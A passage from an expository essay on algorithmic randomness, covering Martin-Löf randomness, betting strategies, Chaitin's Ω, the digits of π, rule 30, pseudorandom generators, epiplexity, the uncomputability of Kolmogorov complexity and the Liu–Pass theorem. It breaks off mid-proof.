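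The lecture notes *Martin-Löf randomness* (2023) prove that it is enough to check the theorem's condition on any infinite computable list of lengths, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, rather than at every n. If a short program prints the first n bits, we can extend it by copying in further bits of the sequence, up to a length on the list that the program works out from n. The longer segment is then compressible by almost the same amount. The notes also show that the sum of 2^(n − K(x_1…x_n)) over all n is finite for a random sequence. The difference between the complexity of an initial segment and its length therefore tends to infinity as n grows.

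The constant c still prevents the definition from applying to any particular finite record. As with Church's definition, putting a million zeros in front of a random sequence leaves it random; here it only raises c. Only a string's deficiency applies to a finite record, and its value depends on the choice of machine.

### Betting against a compressible sequence

Ville's martingales, which describe a gambler's capital at fair odds, give a third way to define the same sequences. A gambler can profit from the same regularity that makes the string with 600 ones compressible. Suppose the gambler starts with one dollar and, after seeing a ones and b zeros, stakes the fraction (a + 1)/(a + b + 2) of the capital on a 1 and the rest on a 0. The stake on the correct bit doubles and the other is lost. After all thousand bits, the gambler has over 21 million dollars, or about 2^24.4, regardless of the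 order of the bits. The exponent matches the 24 bits that the program saved.

A general strategy can exploit every kind of compression at once. The gambler starts with a dollar and sets aside 2^-|p| dollars for each program p, which Kraft's inequality makes affordable. The gambler then bets each of these sums on the bits that its program prints, staking all of it every time. Suppose that p is a program of n − c bits for the first n bits of the sequence. All n bets win, and the sum grows to

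2^-(n−c) × 2^n = 2^c dollars.

Each bit of deficiency therefore doubles the gambler's money. If the deficiencies have no upper bound, neither does the capital.

But no real gambler could follow this strategy, because nobody can compute the stakes. Programs that are still running may yet halt and print something, so a calculation can only approach the capital from below. Schnorr proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no martingale that a program can approximate from below wins an unbounded amount on it. One direction follows from Ville's inequality. If a gambler starts with one dollar, the set of sequences on which the gambler ever reaches 2^k dollars has measure at most 2^-k, so these sets form a Martin-Löf test.

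Schnorr himself objected to such gamblers because, as Petrović (2026) explains in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?*, they never find out how close the current figure is to the true value of their capital. He proposed *computable randomness*, which requires only that no computable martingale wins. This condition is weaker, since some sequences that satisfy it fail a Martin-Löf test. A sequence is *Kolmogorov–Loveland random* if no computable gambler can win on it, even when free to choose which bit to look at or bet on next. Nobody knew whether these gamblers could win on every sequence that fails a Martin-Löf test, and in 2019 *Algorithmic Randomness* still listed this as a long-standing open question.

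Liu and Meng (2026), in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, proved that the freedom to choose the order of the bits does not let a gambler beat every compressible sequence. They illustrate the difficulty with three bits that always contain an even number of ones. A gambler who knows which three bits belong together can read two of them without betting and then bet everything on the third. If the gambler discovers the connection only after reading all three, it wins nothing, although a test can still count the connection against the sequence. Liu and Meng constructed sequences in which infinitely many blocks of bits each satisfy a large system of parity equations like this one. Every independent equation saves one bit, and describing the whole system takes less than half as many bits as there are equations. The blocks are therefore compressible, but no computable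 strategy can identify enough of the connections in time to win an unbounded amount.

Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Base dependence and lowness for Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness*, reports that a version of the proof has been verified in the proof-checking language Lean, and uses the proof to show that there is a number whose base 4 digits are Kolmogorov–Loveland random but whose binary digits are not. Martin-Löf randomness doesn't depend on the base, which counts in its favour, since whether a number is random should not depend on how we write it down. But Schnorr's objection still has some force, because a sequence can be compressible, and so not random by Martin-Löf's definition, without giving any gambler who has to compute the bets a way to get rich.

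### Does the definition do without probability?

The criterion K(x_1…x_n) ≥ n − c contains no probabilities. It compares the length of the shortest program for a string with the length of the string, and we can apply it without assuming that a coin or any other chance process produced the sequence. On this reading, program length gives a meaning to the statement "x is a random sequence", which *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) calls essentially meaningless in classical probability theory.

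On the other reading, the probability is in the n. A fair coin produces any given string of n bits with probability 2^-n, and −log2 of this probability is n. The criterion is therefore one case of a more general one. If μ is any probability measure that a program can compute, a sequence is random with respect to μ when

K(x_1…x_n) ≥ −log2 μ(x_1…x_n) − c for all n.

We get the matching tests by measuring the sets R_k with μ instead of the uniform measure. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019) does this for an arbitrary measure. Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026, first published in 1984) defines the deficiency of a single object in the same way, which in base-2 logarithms is −log2 μ(x) − K(x).

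Whether a string counts as random can depend on the choice of μ. A coin that lands heads six times in ten gives each string with 600 ones in a thousand a probability of about 2^-971. The string with the 976-bit program had a deficiency of about 24 bits for a fair coin, but it has none for this coin, because its program is no shorter than 971 bits. Eagle's two dice, with 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else, are a more extreme example. A million throws typically give a record with a complexity of about 183,000 bits. That record is orderly relative to a fair coin, with a deficiency of more than 800,000 bits, but it has almost no deficiency relative to the dice that produced it.

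Every computable sequence is random with respect to some measure. A machine that always prints the bits of π gives each initial segment of π a probability of 1. Since −log2 1 = 0, the criterion requires only that K(x_1…x_n) be at least −c, which is always true. Levin notes that a single distribution can make every object look random. If each string x has a probability of about 2^-K(x), then −log2 of that probability is about K(x), and no string has a noticeable deficiency. Terwijn concludes that there can be no absolute notion of randomness, and that we must always specify what an object is random with respect to.

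A defender of the first reading can reply that the uniform measure need not involve chance. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each string is a fraction 2^-n of the total. If we read sequences as numbers between 0 and 1, the uniform measure of an interval is its length, so the interval from 3/4 to 1 has measure 1/4. Martin-Löf's tests then reject sets that are small in this sense.

This reply is right about chance, but it doesn't get rid of the measure. When we take a string's own length as the standard, we choose the uniform measure, even if we never mention it. We are deciding that all strings of the same length count equally, and a person who throws Eagle's dice has no reason to decide that. The claim that the definition makes no reference to probability is therefore true of K, which is the same whatever process we have in mind, and of the formula K(x_1…x_n) ≥ n − c as written, but false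 of the judgement that a sequence is random, which depends on what we compare K with.

We need probability when we use the definition to judge whether a coin is fair. We suspect a coin that produces a highly compressible record because a fair coin would almost never produce one, and the theorem that almost all sequences are Martin-Löf random is about the uniform measure. Without probability, we would know that the record has a short program but not why this is evidence that the coin is unfair. Kolmogorov, who axiomatized probability theory and later helped found the theory of program length, did not think the later theory should replace the earlier one. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes his view that the established construction of probability theory needed no change, and that the study of infinite sequences was of interest for the algorithmic side of mathematics.

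### A random number with a one-sentence definition

Some sequences are Martin-Löf random although no chance process produced them. The best known is the binary expansion of Chaitin's number Ω, which is the probability that a universal machine halts if coin flips supply its program:

Ω = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that halt.

The sum defining Ω is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, and it is less than 1 because some programs never halt. Ω is a fixed number once we have chosen the machine, even though its definition involves coin flips. That definition takes one sentence, yet there is a constant c such that, for every n, no program shorter than n − c bits prints the first n bits of Ω.

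To see why, suppose we know the first n bits of Ω. We run all programs in parallel and add 2^-|p| to a total whenever a program p halts. The total approaches Ω from below, so it eventually reaches the number that the n bits represent. From then on, the total is less than 2^-n below Ω. Any program of n bits or fewer that has not halted by then will never halt, because halting would add at least 2^-n and push the total past Ω.

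We now know every program of up to n bits that halts, and we have seen what each of them prints. Take the first string, in order of length and then alphabetically, that none of them printed. Its complexity is more than n. But we worked it out from the first n bits of Ω by a fixed procedure, so its complexity can exceed that of those n bits by at most a constant c. Therefore

n < K(the first n bits of Ω) + c,

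and by the Levin–Schnorr theorem, Ω is random.

The one-sentence definition does not conflict with this result, because it isn't a program that prints digits. A program can produce better and better lower estimates of Ω, but it can't determine when a digit has reached its final value, because another program that has not halted yet may still halt and change the digit. Like the phrase in Berry's paradox, the definition of Ω is a description in words that no machine can carry out. Randomness in Martin-Löf's sense therefore rules out a program for the digits, but not a definition. Terwijn mentions a reason not to define "random" as "not definable". The axioms of set theory are consistent with every set being definable, and in that case no sequence would be random.

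Every universal machine has its own Ω. A number is the Ω of some universal machine exactly when it is Martin-Löf random and a program can approximate it from below. Franklin and Porter report that Cristian Calude and colleagues began the proof of this result and that Antonín Kučera and Theodore Slaman completed it. Changing finitely many digits preserves both properties, so some universal machine has an Ω that begins with a million zeros.

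It may seem odd that a random sequence like Ω can contain so much useful information. A program that searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to a conjecture halts only if it finds one. With unlimited time, the first thousand bits of Ω would therefore be enough to settle every conjecture for which such a program is at most a thousand bits long. *Algorithmic Randomness* compares finding this information in a random sequence to choosing a thousand characters at random and finding that they contain instructions for making a soufflé. Coin tosses would almost certainly not produce a sequence like Ω, since the sequences from which one can solve the halting problem have measure zero.

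## How can a sequence from a short program pass every test we try?

Every sequence that a program can print fails some Martin-Löf test. The binary digits of π fail the test whose list k contains a single string, the first k bits of π. R_k, the set of sequences that begin with that string, has measure exactly 2^-k, and π belongs to every R_k. But only someone who already suspected π would think of running this test. The tests that statisticians usually run detect general faults, such as too many ones or a block that appears too often, and a sequence can have none of these faults and still come from a very short program.

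### The digits of π

In 1853 William Shanks published π to 607 decimal places, calculated by hand. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan later noticed that only 44 of these digits were sevens, instead of the expected 61 or so. The shortage is weaker evidence of a pattern than it looks. If all digits are equally likely, the probability that a given digit comes up 44 times or fewer is a little over 1 percent. But De Morgan would have been just as struck by a shortage of any other digit, so the relevant probability is about one in ten. A chi-squared test, which combines the deviations of all ten counts into one number, gives 7.3 for Shanks's digits, which is below the average of 9 for truly random digits.

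The modern version of De Morgan's question is whether π is *normal*. A number is normal in base ten if every digit has a limiting frequency of 1/10, every pair of digits 1/100, and so on for longer blocks. *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π* (Trueb, 2016) counted every block of one, two and three digits in the first 22.4 trillion decimal digits and found all the frequencies consistent with normality. *An Empirical Approach to the Normality of π* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2012) reached the same result for about four trillion digits in base 16. According to *Digits of pi* (2025), Simon Plouffe searched the first trillion decimal digits for patterns in 2022 and found none.

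The largest test so far uses the 314 trillion digits of π that a record computation produced at the end of 2025. In *Can π generate itself?*, Razeto and Rossi (2026) cut these digits into blocks and read each pair of blocks as the coordinates of a point in a square. If the points are spread evenly, a fraction π/4 of them should land inside the quarter circle that fits in the square. About 17.6 trillion of the 22.4 trillion points did, which gives an estimate for π of 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. The true value is 1.4 standard errors away, which is unremarkable. This is a weak test of disorder, because a regular grid of points would also have given a good estimate. Razeto and Rossi also counted how often each of the ten million possible seven-digit blocks appeared, and found no bias.

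Razeto and Rossi wrote in August 2026 that nobody had proved that π is normal, and no proof had appeared by early December. Mathematicians can't even prove that half the binary digits of √2 are ones. A claimed proof from 2006 relied on a condition that *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false* (Stephan, 2026) refutes with computer-checked proofs.

Proving that π is normal would not show that it is random, because Champernowne's sequence is predictable but also normal. The number whose digits list the primes is normal too, as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) points out.

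### Rule 30

One might suspect that π looks irregular because of the mathematics of the circle. Rule 30 suggests that much less is enough. It is a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells, each 1 or 0, that a fixed rule updates all at once. If L, C and R are the old values of a cell's left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour, the cell's new value is

L XOR (C OR R),

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Starting from a single 1 in a row of zeros, the first five rows are:

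```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The left side of the pattern soon settles into regular stripes, but the column below the starting cell doesn't. It begins 11011100110001011001. This program prints the first million bits of it:

```
r=1
for t in range(10**6):
 print(r>>t&1,end="");r^=2*r|4*r
```

With the end marker, it has 60 characters, or 480 bits, about half the length of the program for π.

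Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the first billion bits of the column contain 500,025,038 ones. This is 25,038 more than half, and the number of heads in a billion fair coin flips would differ from half by at least that much about one time in nine. For many years the software Mathematica used rule 30 to generate its random integers.

As with π, little has been proved about this column. Wolfram offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions: whether the column ever starts repeating, whether ones and zeros are equally frequent in the limit, and whether the nth bit can be computed in fewer than about n steps. In October 2026 a project website, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, listed all three as open. Erica Jen came closest to an answer in 1986, when she proved that no two columns can both become periodic.

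A billion irregular bits do not settle the first question, because some automata behave irregularly for a while and then become regular. Wolfram found a similar rule, with four colours instead of two, whose central column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays one colour for at least a million more. He strongly suspects that rule 30 never does this, but he knows of no way to prove it.

### Congruential generators and BigCrush

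Programs that need random numbers for simulations or games usually get them from ordinary arithmetic. A *linear congruential generator* keeps a number s, its *state*, and computes the next one by

s_i = (a × s_(i−1) + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a start at 0, the states are

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9,

and then 0 again. The list looks jumbled at first, but even and odd numbers alternate. If m is a power of 2, the last binary digit of the state always has a period of at most 2, the second to last a period of at most 4, and so on. All sixteen numbers also occur exactly once before the cycle starts again, whereas sixteen random draws would almost certainly include repeats. Generators can hide the first fault by printing only the leading digits of the state. A larger m postpones the second.

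A *permuted congruential generator* uses the same recurrence but scrambles each state before printing it. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) describes a small version with a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs. If the state is 1011001011010110, the generator XORs the left half, 10110010, with the right half, 11010110, to get 01100100. The first three bits of the state, 101, are 5 in binary, so it rotates the result five places to the right and outputs 00100011. The leading bits have the longest periods, so mixing them into the others removes the short cycles. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, uses a version with a 128-bit state as its default generator.

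Designers check such generators with *BigCrush*, a battery of 106 statistical tests that Pierre L'Ecuyer and Richard Simard published in 2007. It draws hundreds of billions of numbers from a generator. One test treats the numbers as birthdays in a very long year and counts how often the same gap between neighbouring birthdays recurs. Others fill square tables with bits and compute their rank, or use the bits to steer a random walk. For each test, BigCrush calculates how often truly random numbers would give a result as extreme as the generator's, and the generator fails if they almost never would. Tao and Barkeshli report that linear congruential generators need a state of 88 bits to pass the whole battery, while permuted ones pass with 49 bits or fewer.

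A one-line recurrence with a large enough state therefore passes one of the toughest collections of tests in general use. Yet if a linear generator prints its whole state, anyone who knows m can predict it after three numbers. Suppose we see 0, 3, 2 and know that m = 16. Subtracting neighbouring states cancels the constant c, so a × (3 − 0) must leave the same remainder as 2 − 3 = −1 when divided by 16, which is 15. Therefore a = 5, and c = 3 because 3 follows 0. Permuted generators are harder to predict, but Tao and Barkeshli cite a published attack that works when a and m are known, and they trained neural networks that predict small versions without being given a.

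### Generators that pass every fast test

BigCrush is a fixed list of tests, and a generator can pass them all and still fail a test designed around its recurrence. Cryptographers need more, because an attacker trying to predict their random bits may think of a new test. They therefore require a generator to pass every test that runs fast, including those nobody has written.

Let G be a fast program that stretches a *seed* s of k random bits into a longer string of n bits. A test D is any program that reads n bits and answers 1 or 0. G is a *pseudorandom generator* if, for every fast test D,

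|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| is negligible,

where u is a row of n fair coin flips. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k, and "negligible" means that the difference eventually falls below 1/k^c for every c. This is the definition that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use. It goes back to work by Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali in 1982.

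The definition is about a random seed, not any single output. We must fix the test before drawing the seed, so a test with one particular output written into it will almost never receive that output.

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that one kind of test is enough to cover every fast test. A generator is pseudorandom exactly when no fast program that sees the first bits of an output can predict the next bit with probability noticeably above 1/2.

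We can turn a predictor into a test by running it on the first i − 1 bits and outputting 1 if it predicts bit i correctly. The test outputs 1 half the time on coin flips and more often on the generator's output.

For the other direction, suppose some test D returns 1 more often on the generator's output than on coin flips, by a margin ε. Consider strings whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin flips. The string is all coin flips when i = 0 and all generator output when i = n. As i goes from 0 to n, the probability that D returns 1 rises by ε in total, so at some step it rises by at least ε/n. That step changes only bit i, from a coin flip to the generator's bit. To predict this bit, we put a random guess after the first i − 1 bits, fill the rest of the string with coin flips, and run D. If D returns 1, we keep the guess, and otherwise we reverse it. A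 short calculation shows that the prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n. Since n is at most a fixed power of k, this advantage is noticeable whenever ε is.

The linear generator that prints its whole state therefore fails the definition, whatever its size. A true pseudorandom generator passes every block-frequency test that we have time to run, and we know this without running them. The same holds for any other fast use of its bits. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort took noticeably longer with a pseudorandom generator's bits than with coin flips, timing it would be a fast test that the generator fails, which the definition rules out.

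Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and cryptography relies on the assumption that they exist.

### A gigabyte from a 256-bit key

Many programs generate random bits by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key, which serves as the seed, and joining the results. ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, takes a 256-bit key. Suppose someone tosses a coin 256 times to get a key, then uses ChaCha20 to fill a one-gigabyte file, which is eight billion bits.

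A full implementation of ChaCha20 fits into fewer than 500 characters of Python, or 4,000 bits. Adding the 256-bit key gives a program for the file of under 4,300 bits. The file's randomness deficiency is therefore at least 7,999,995,700, so by the definition in the previous section it is about as far from random as a string of that length can be. The chance that eight billion coin flips would be this compressible is less than one in 2^7,999,995,000.

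If ChaCha20 is as good as cryptographers believe, no test that anyone has time to run will distinguish the file from coin flips. The number of ones will be four billion, give or take about 45,000. Every short block of bits will occur about as often as expected. A compression program like zip won't make the file smaller, because doing so would distinguish it from coin flips.

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run, but this program is fast as well as short. An ordinary laptop can use it to print the gigabyte in a few seconds, so the file also has low *time-bounded complexity*, written K^t(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The program is hard to find because we lack a practical way to recover the key from the file. We could try every key until one reproduces the file, but there are 2^256 keys, or about 10^77. Goldberg and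 colleagues also ask whether one can find a short description efficiently, and not only whether it exists.

### What an observer with limited time can learn

The gigabyte's complexity is at most 4,300 bits. The process that produced it has a Shannon entropy of 256 bits, since only the key was random. But to someone without the key, the eight billion bits might as well be coin flips. Neither number reflects this, so Finzi and colleagues define two quantities that do.

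They start from models that a fast program can run. A *T-time model* is a program P that can calculate the probability P(x) it assigns to any string x of n bits, and can also draw random strings with those probabilities, each within T(n) steps. For a random source of data X, let P* be the model that minimizes

|P| + the average of log2(1/P(X)).

The first term is the length of the model in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the model's help. Each term, taken at the best model, gets its own name:

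- The *epiplexity* of X, S_T(X), is |P*|.
- The *time-bounded entropy* of X, H_T(X), is the average of log2(1/P*(X)).

Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that an observer can extract from the data in the time allowed, and time-bounded entropy is meant to measure what still looks random afterwards. For n coin flips, the best model assigns probability 2^-n to every string. This model is short, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about n. Both values are small for a source that prints either 010101… or 101010….

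Their main theorem is about pseudorandom generators. Write G(U_k) for the output of a generator on a random seed of k bits, and ε(k) for the largest advantage that a fast test has against it. If the models may take any polynomial amount of time, then

n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c, and S(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k).

Because ε(k) is negligible, the time-bounded entropy is within a few bits of its maximum and the epiplexity is close to constant. To a fast observer, the output is almost entirely noise, with next to nothing to learn. A fast model that did much better would have to give typical outputs a probability well above 2^-n. Probabilities sum to 1, so only a small share of all strings can have one that high. Calculating P(x) and checking whether it is unusually high would then be a fast test that distinguishes the generator from coin flips. A model that averaged over all the seeds would predict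 the output far better, but it would need about 2^k steps.

This is consistent with the file's low time-bounded complexity, because a program that prints one particular file can contain its key, while the model has to be chosen before the key is drawn. If we apply the definition to a source that always produces our one gigabyte, the best model contains the key, so the epiplexity is at most about 4,300 bits and the time-bounded entropy is practically zero. The theorem therefore describes what an observer lacks when the key is unknown, and it doesn't imply that the individual file is any more random. It also concerns growing key lengths, so it is only a guide for ChaCha20 with its fixed 256-bit key.

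A second theorem states that a generator raises the time-bounded entropy from about k bits to nearly n. Kolmogorov complexity cannot grow this way, because applying a fixed program to a string adds at most the length of that program, plus a constant. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information for an observer with limited time, though here the new information is only noise.

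They also tried to measure the two quantities, using neural networks as models because nobody can search through all programs. A network's *log loss* on a piece of data is log2(1/p), where p is the probability it had assigned to that piece. The loss at the end of training estimates the time-bounded entropy. The simpler of their two estimates of epiplexity adds up how far the loss was above its final level throughout training. This estimate is small if the loss never falls, because the network has learned nothing, and also if the loss falls at once, because there was little to learn.

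In one experiment, networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row that a cellular automaton makes of it after 48 steps. The dataset contained 100 million *tokens*, the units in which such networks read data. Finzi and colleagues compared three rules:

| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOT L | low | low |
| 30 | L XOR (C OR R) | maximal | none |
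| 54 | C XOR (L OR R) | medium | high |

Rule 15 flips each cell and moves it one place to the right, so after 48 steps the row has only shifted, and the networks learned this quickly. With rule 30, their loss did not improve. With rule 54, it kept falling slowly as they trained with more computing power. The formulas for rules 30 and 54 differ only in that L and C are swapped, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much structure an observer will find in its output.

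For rule 30, however, a fast program can predict every cell of the final row correctly by applying the rule 48 times, which takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. By the definition, the time-bounded entropy of the final row given the first is therefore close to zero for any reasonable time limit. The maximal value in the experiment reflects what these networks managed to learn, and is only an upper bound on the entropy that a fast program could achieve.

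Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using only eight steps and comparing both directions. A network's loss reached the theoretical minimum when it had to predict the later row from the earlier one, but stayed above the minimum when it had to recover the earlier row from the later one. Researchers believe that rule 30 is itself a one-way function, but nobody has proved that it can't be run backwards quickly.

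## Can anyone find out whether a short program exists?

Anyone who has the ChaCha20 key can run a program of under 4,300 bits that outputs the gigabyte file, which proves that such a short program exists. Someone who has only the file would need a way to compute K(x) from x, and no program can do this for every string, however long it runs.

### Why no program computes K

Suppose somebody has written a Python function `K` that takes any string and returns its complexity on the Python machine we used for π. We can add three lines to it:

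```
n=1
while K(bin(n)[3:])<=10**9:n+=1
print(bin(n)[3:])
```

Here `bin(n)[3:]` is the number n in binary without its leading 1. As n increases, this expression gives every binary string in order of length and then alphabetically. The program prints the first string whose complexity is above a billion bits, then stops. Such a string exists by the counting argument.

The three lines take up less than 450 bits. If the text of `K` takes up a megabyte, which is eight million bits, the whole program has fewer than 8,000,450 bits. Yet it would print a string that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so `K` cannot exist. If its text were longer than a billion bits, we could replace the 9 with a larger number, which would add only a few characters. The argument is Berry's paradox again, except that the function `K` would let a machine carry out the paradoxical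 description.

The same argument limits programs that compute only lower bounds. Suppose a program returns, for each string x, a number that is never above K(x). If it ever returned more than a billion, we could put it in place of `K` and get the same contradiction. So no such program can return a number much larger than the length of its own text.

Upper bounds are easier to get. We can run all programs side by side, giving one step to the first program, then two steps to each of the first two, then three to each of the first three, and so on. For every string x, we record the shortest program that has printed it so far. The length of that program can only go down, and it reaches K(x) as soon as one of the shortest programs for x halts. But we can't tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x and halt.

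Knowing how long to wait would solve the halting problem. Let T be a number of steps within which every string of m bits has had one of its shortest programs halt. Suppose some program q halts, but only after more than T steps. We could then run q, count its steps, run every program shorter than m bits for that many steps, and print the first m-bit string that none of them printed. That string has a complexity of at least m. But to print it we needed only q, the number m and a fixed instruction, so

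m ≤ |q| + 2 log2 m + c.

Any program shorter than m − 2 log2 m − c bits therefore halts within T steps or not at all. Someone with a table of the complexities of all m-bit strings could find T by waiting until the estimates matched the table. Conversely, someone who could solve the halting problem could discard the programs that never halt, run the others to the end and read off K, so computing K and solving the halting problem are equally hard.

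### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

A proof for a particular string may still be possible without a general method. Similarly, no program solves the halting problem, but a little algebra proves that the search for a fraction whose square is 2 never halts. But in the early 1970s, Chaitin showed that proofs about K are limited too.

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference for which a program can check whether a given text is a valid proof. The usual axioms of set theory form such a system, and nearly all of mathematics follows from them. We assume that the system proves no false statements about K. A program can then go through all texts in order of length, check whether each one is a proof of "K(x) > 4000" for some string x, and print x and halt if it finds one.

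Suppose this program, including the proof checker, has 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. If it ever halted, a 4,000-bit program would have printed a string that the system had proved to have a complexity above 4,000 bits, so the system would have proved something false. The system therefore contains no such proof for any string. This is *Chaitin's incompleteness theorem*. For every such formal system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any string x. L depends on the axioms and the choice of universal machine. For the usual axioms of mathematics, people often put it at a few thousand bits.

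Almost all of these unprovable statements are true. If we toss a coin a million times, the counting argument shows that the record's complexity is almost certainly at least 999,980, but we can't prove that it is above a few thousand. Monroe notes in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) that a fixed system can prove only finitely many strings to be nearly incompressible, although almost all long strings are.

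We could add the statement "the complexity of this record is at least 999,980" to the axioms, since the chance that it is false is less than one in a million. The new system would prove a lower bound far above the old limit. This doesn't contradict Chaitin's theorem, because the limit rises too. The new axioms contain the whole record, so the program that searches for proofs is a million bits longer, and the limit increases with the length of that program.

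Finding one short program therefore proves that a sequence is compressible, as it does for the bits of π. Years of searching may turn up no short program for a record of coin tosses, but that failure never proves that the record is incompressible.

### What a search can find

If the machines are very small, one can try them all. Rule 30 is one of 256 rules of its kind, because each rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight possible combinations of a cell and its two neighbours. Someone who had the first hundred bits of Rule 30's central column, and suspected that such a rule had produced them, could run all 256 rules and find a match in about a second.

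Turing machines with five states and two symbols are a much larger class. Each machine has ten instructions with 21 possibilities each, so there are 21^10 (about 17 trillion) machines, and naming one takes about 44 bits. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that any of them that halts when started on a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps. We can therefore list the output of every machine that halts, because any machine still running after that many steps will never halt.

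The *Busy Beaver* value for k is the longest finite run of any machine with k states. Exhaustive search can't continue indefinitely because these values eventually become unprovable. Monroe describes the reason, which goes back to Scott Aaronson. For a large enough k, one of the machines searches for a contradiction in set theory and halts if it finds one. If the Busy Beaver value for k could be proved in set theory, then so could the consistency of set theory, by checking that this machine is still running after that many steps. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

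Levin found a way in the 1970s to search through programs of all lengths without getting stuck on those that never halt. In round i of *Levin search*, we run every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so that each extra bit of length halves a program's time. By Kraft's inequality, round i takes at most 2^i steps in total. If a program p prints x after t steps, the search finds it, or another program for x, no later than the first round in which 2^(i−|p|) is at least t. Adding up the rounds, the search takes at most about

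4 × 2^|p| × t

steps, apart from the work of switching between programs and comparing their outputs with x.

The search ends with a program that minimizes |p| + log2 t rounded up to a whole number. Goldberg and colleagues define Levin's complexity Kt(x), written without a superscript, as this minimum. Unlike K(x), it is computable, because a program that copies x always puts an upper limit on the search. But the search can miss a shorter program that runs for much longer.

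The factor 2^|p| doesn't depend on the length of the string, so it is the same for a thousand bits of rule 30 as for a million, but it is usually far too large for the search to be practical. Even the Python program for a million zeros has 136 bits, and 2^136 is about 10^41. On a machine where a 20-bit program was enough, the search would take about four trillion steps, or a little over an hour at a billion steps per second. For the gigabyte, even a machine with ChaCha20 built in would still face a factor of 2^256 because of the 256-bit key.

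### Setting a time limit

The halting problem does not prevent us from computing the time-bounded complexity K^t(x). We can run every program that is no longer than the one that copies x, stop each after t steps, and take the shortest that printed x. This method is always correct, but for a string of n bits it takes about 2^n × t steps, which is infeasible even for n = 100. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, recount that Soviet researchers were already considering in the 1960s whether the problem requires such a brute-force search.

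Goldberg and colleagues' October 2026 survey covers a yes-or-no version of this question called MINKT. The problem is to decide, given a string x and numbers s and t, whether K^t(x) is at most s. MINKT belongs to *NP*, the class of problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a fast program can check. Here the proof is the short program itself. A no answer means that x has no such program, and again there is no obvious proof of that. *P* is the class of problems that a fast program can solve outright. If P = NP, a fast program could answer every MINKT question and so compute K^t.

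If one-way functions exist, MINKT is not in P. Nobody has shown that it is *NP-complete*, which would mean that a fast method for it gives a fast method for every problem in NP. Even less is certain about the corresponding problem for Levin's Kt. A program can solve it in exponential time, and some problems solvable in exponential time are provably outside P, but proving that the Kt problem is outside P is a long-standing open problem, according to Goldberg and colleagues.

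Without a time limit, K(x) + K(y|x) and K(y) + K(x|y) agree up to a small error, because both measure the complexity of x and y together. Goldberg and colleagues note that this equation does not hold in general for time-bounded complexity. Suppose x is a pair of large primes and y is their product. A short program can quickly compute y from x. A short program can also recover x from y by trying every possible divisor, but this takes far too long for large numbers. Multiplying primes is a standard candidate for a one-way function.

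### The Liu–Pass theorem

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is *mildly hard on average*. This means that, for some polynomial p(n), every fast program, even one that can toss coins, fails to compute K^t(x) for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings x once n is large enough. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n steps, where ε is any positive constant.

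The condition has to be weak because an approximate answer is easy to compute for most strings. A program that always answers n, the length of the string, is within d log2 n of the true value for all but about one in n^d strings, since few strings are compressible. Liu and Pass show that if computing K^t exactly is mildly hard, then doing slightly better than this trivial method is also mildly hard.

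Suppose first that K^t is mildly hard on average. Then we can construct a one-way function. Liu and Pass use plain programs here, so every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits that prints it. Their function f takes a number ℓ between 1 and n + c and a row of n + c bits. It runs the first ℓ bits of the row as a program for t steps and outputs ℓ and the string the program printed. f is fast to compute. Inverting f on the output (ℓ, x) means finding a program of ℓ bits that prints x within t steps.

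A perfect inverter would give us K^t(x) immediately. We would ask it to invert (1, x), (2, x), (3, x) and so on, check each program it returns by running it, and stop at the first one that works. A real inverter may fail on some outputs of f, however, and these might include the ones we need. Suppose K^t(x) = w. On a random input, f chooses ℓ = w with probability 1/(n + c), and the first w bits are then a shortest program for x with probability at least 2^-w. Since w is at most n + c, f outputs (w, x) with probability at least

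2^-n / (2^c × (n + c)).

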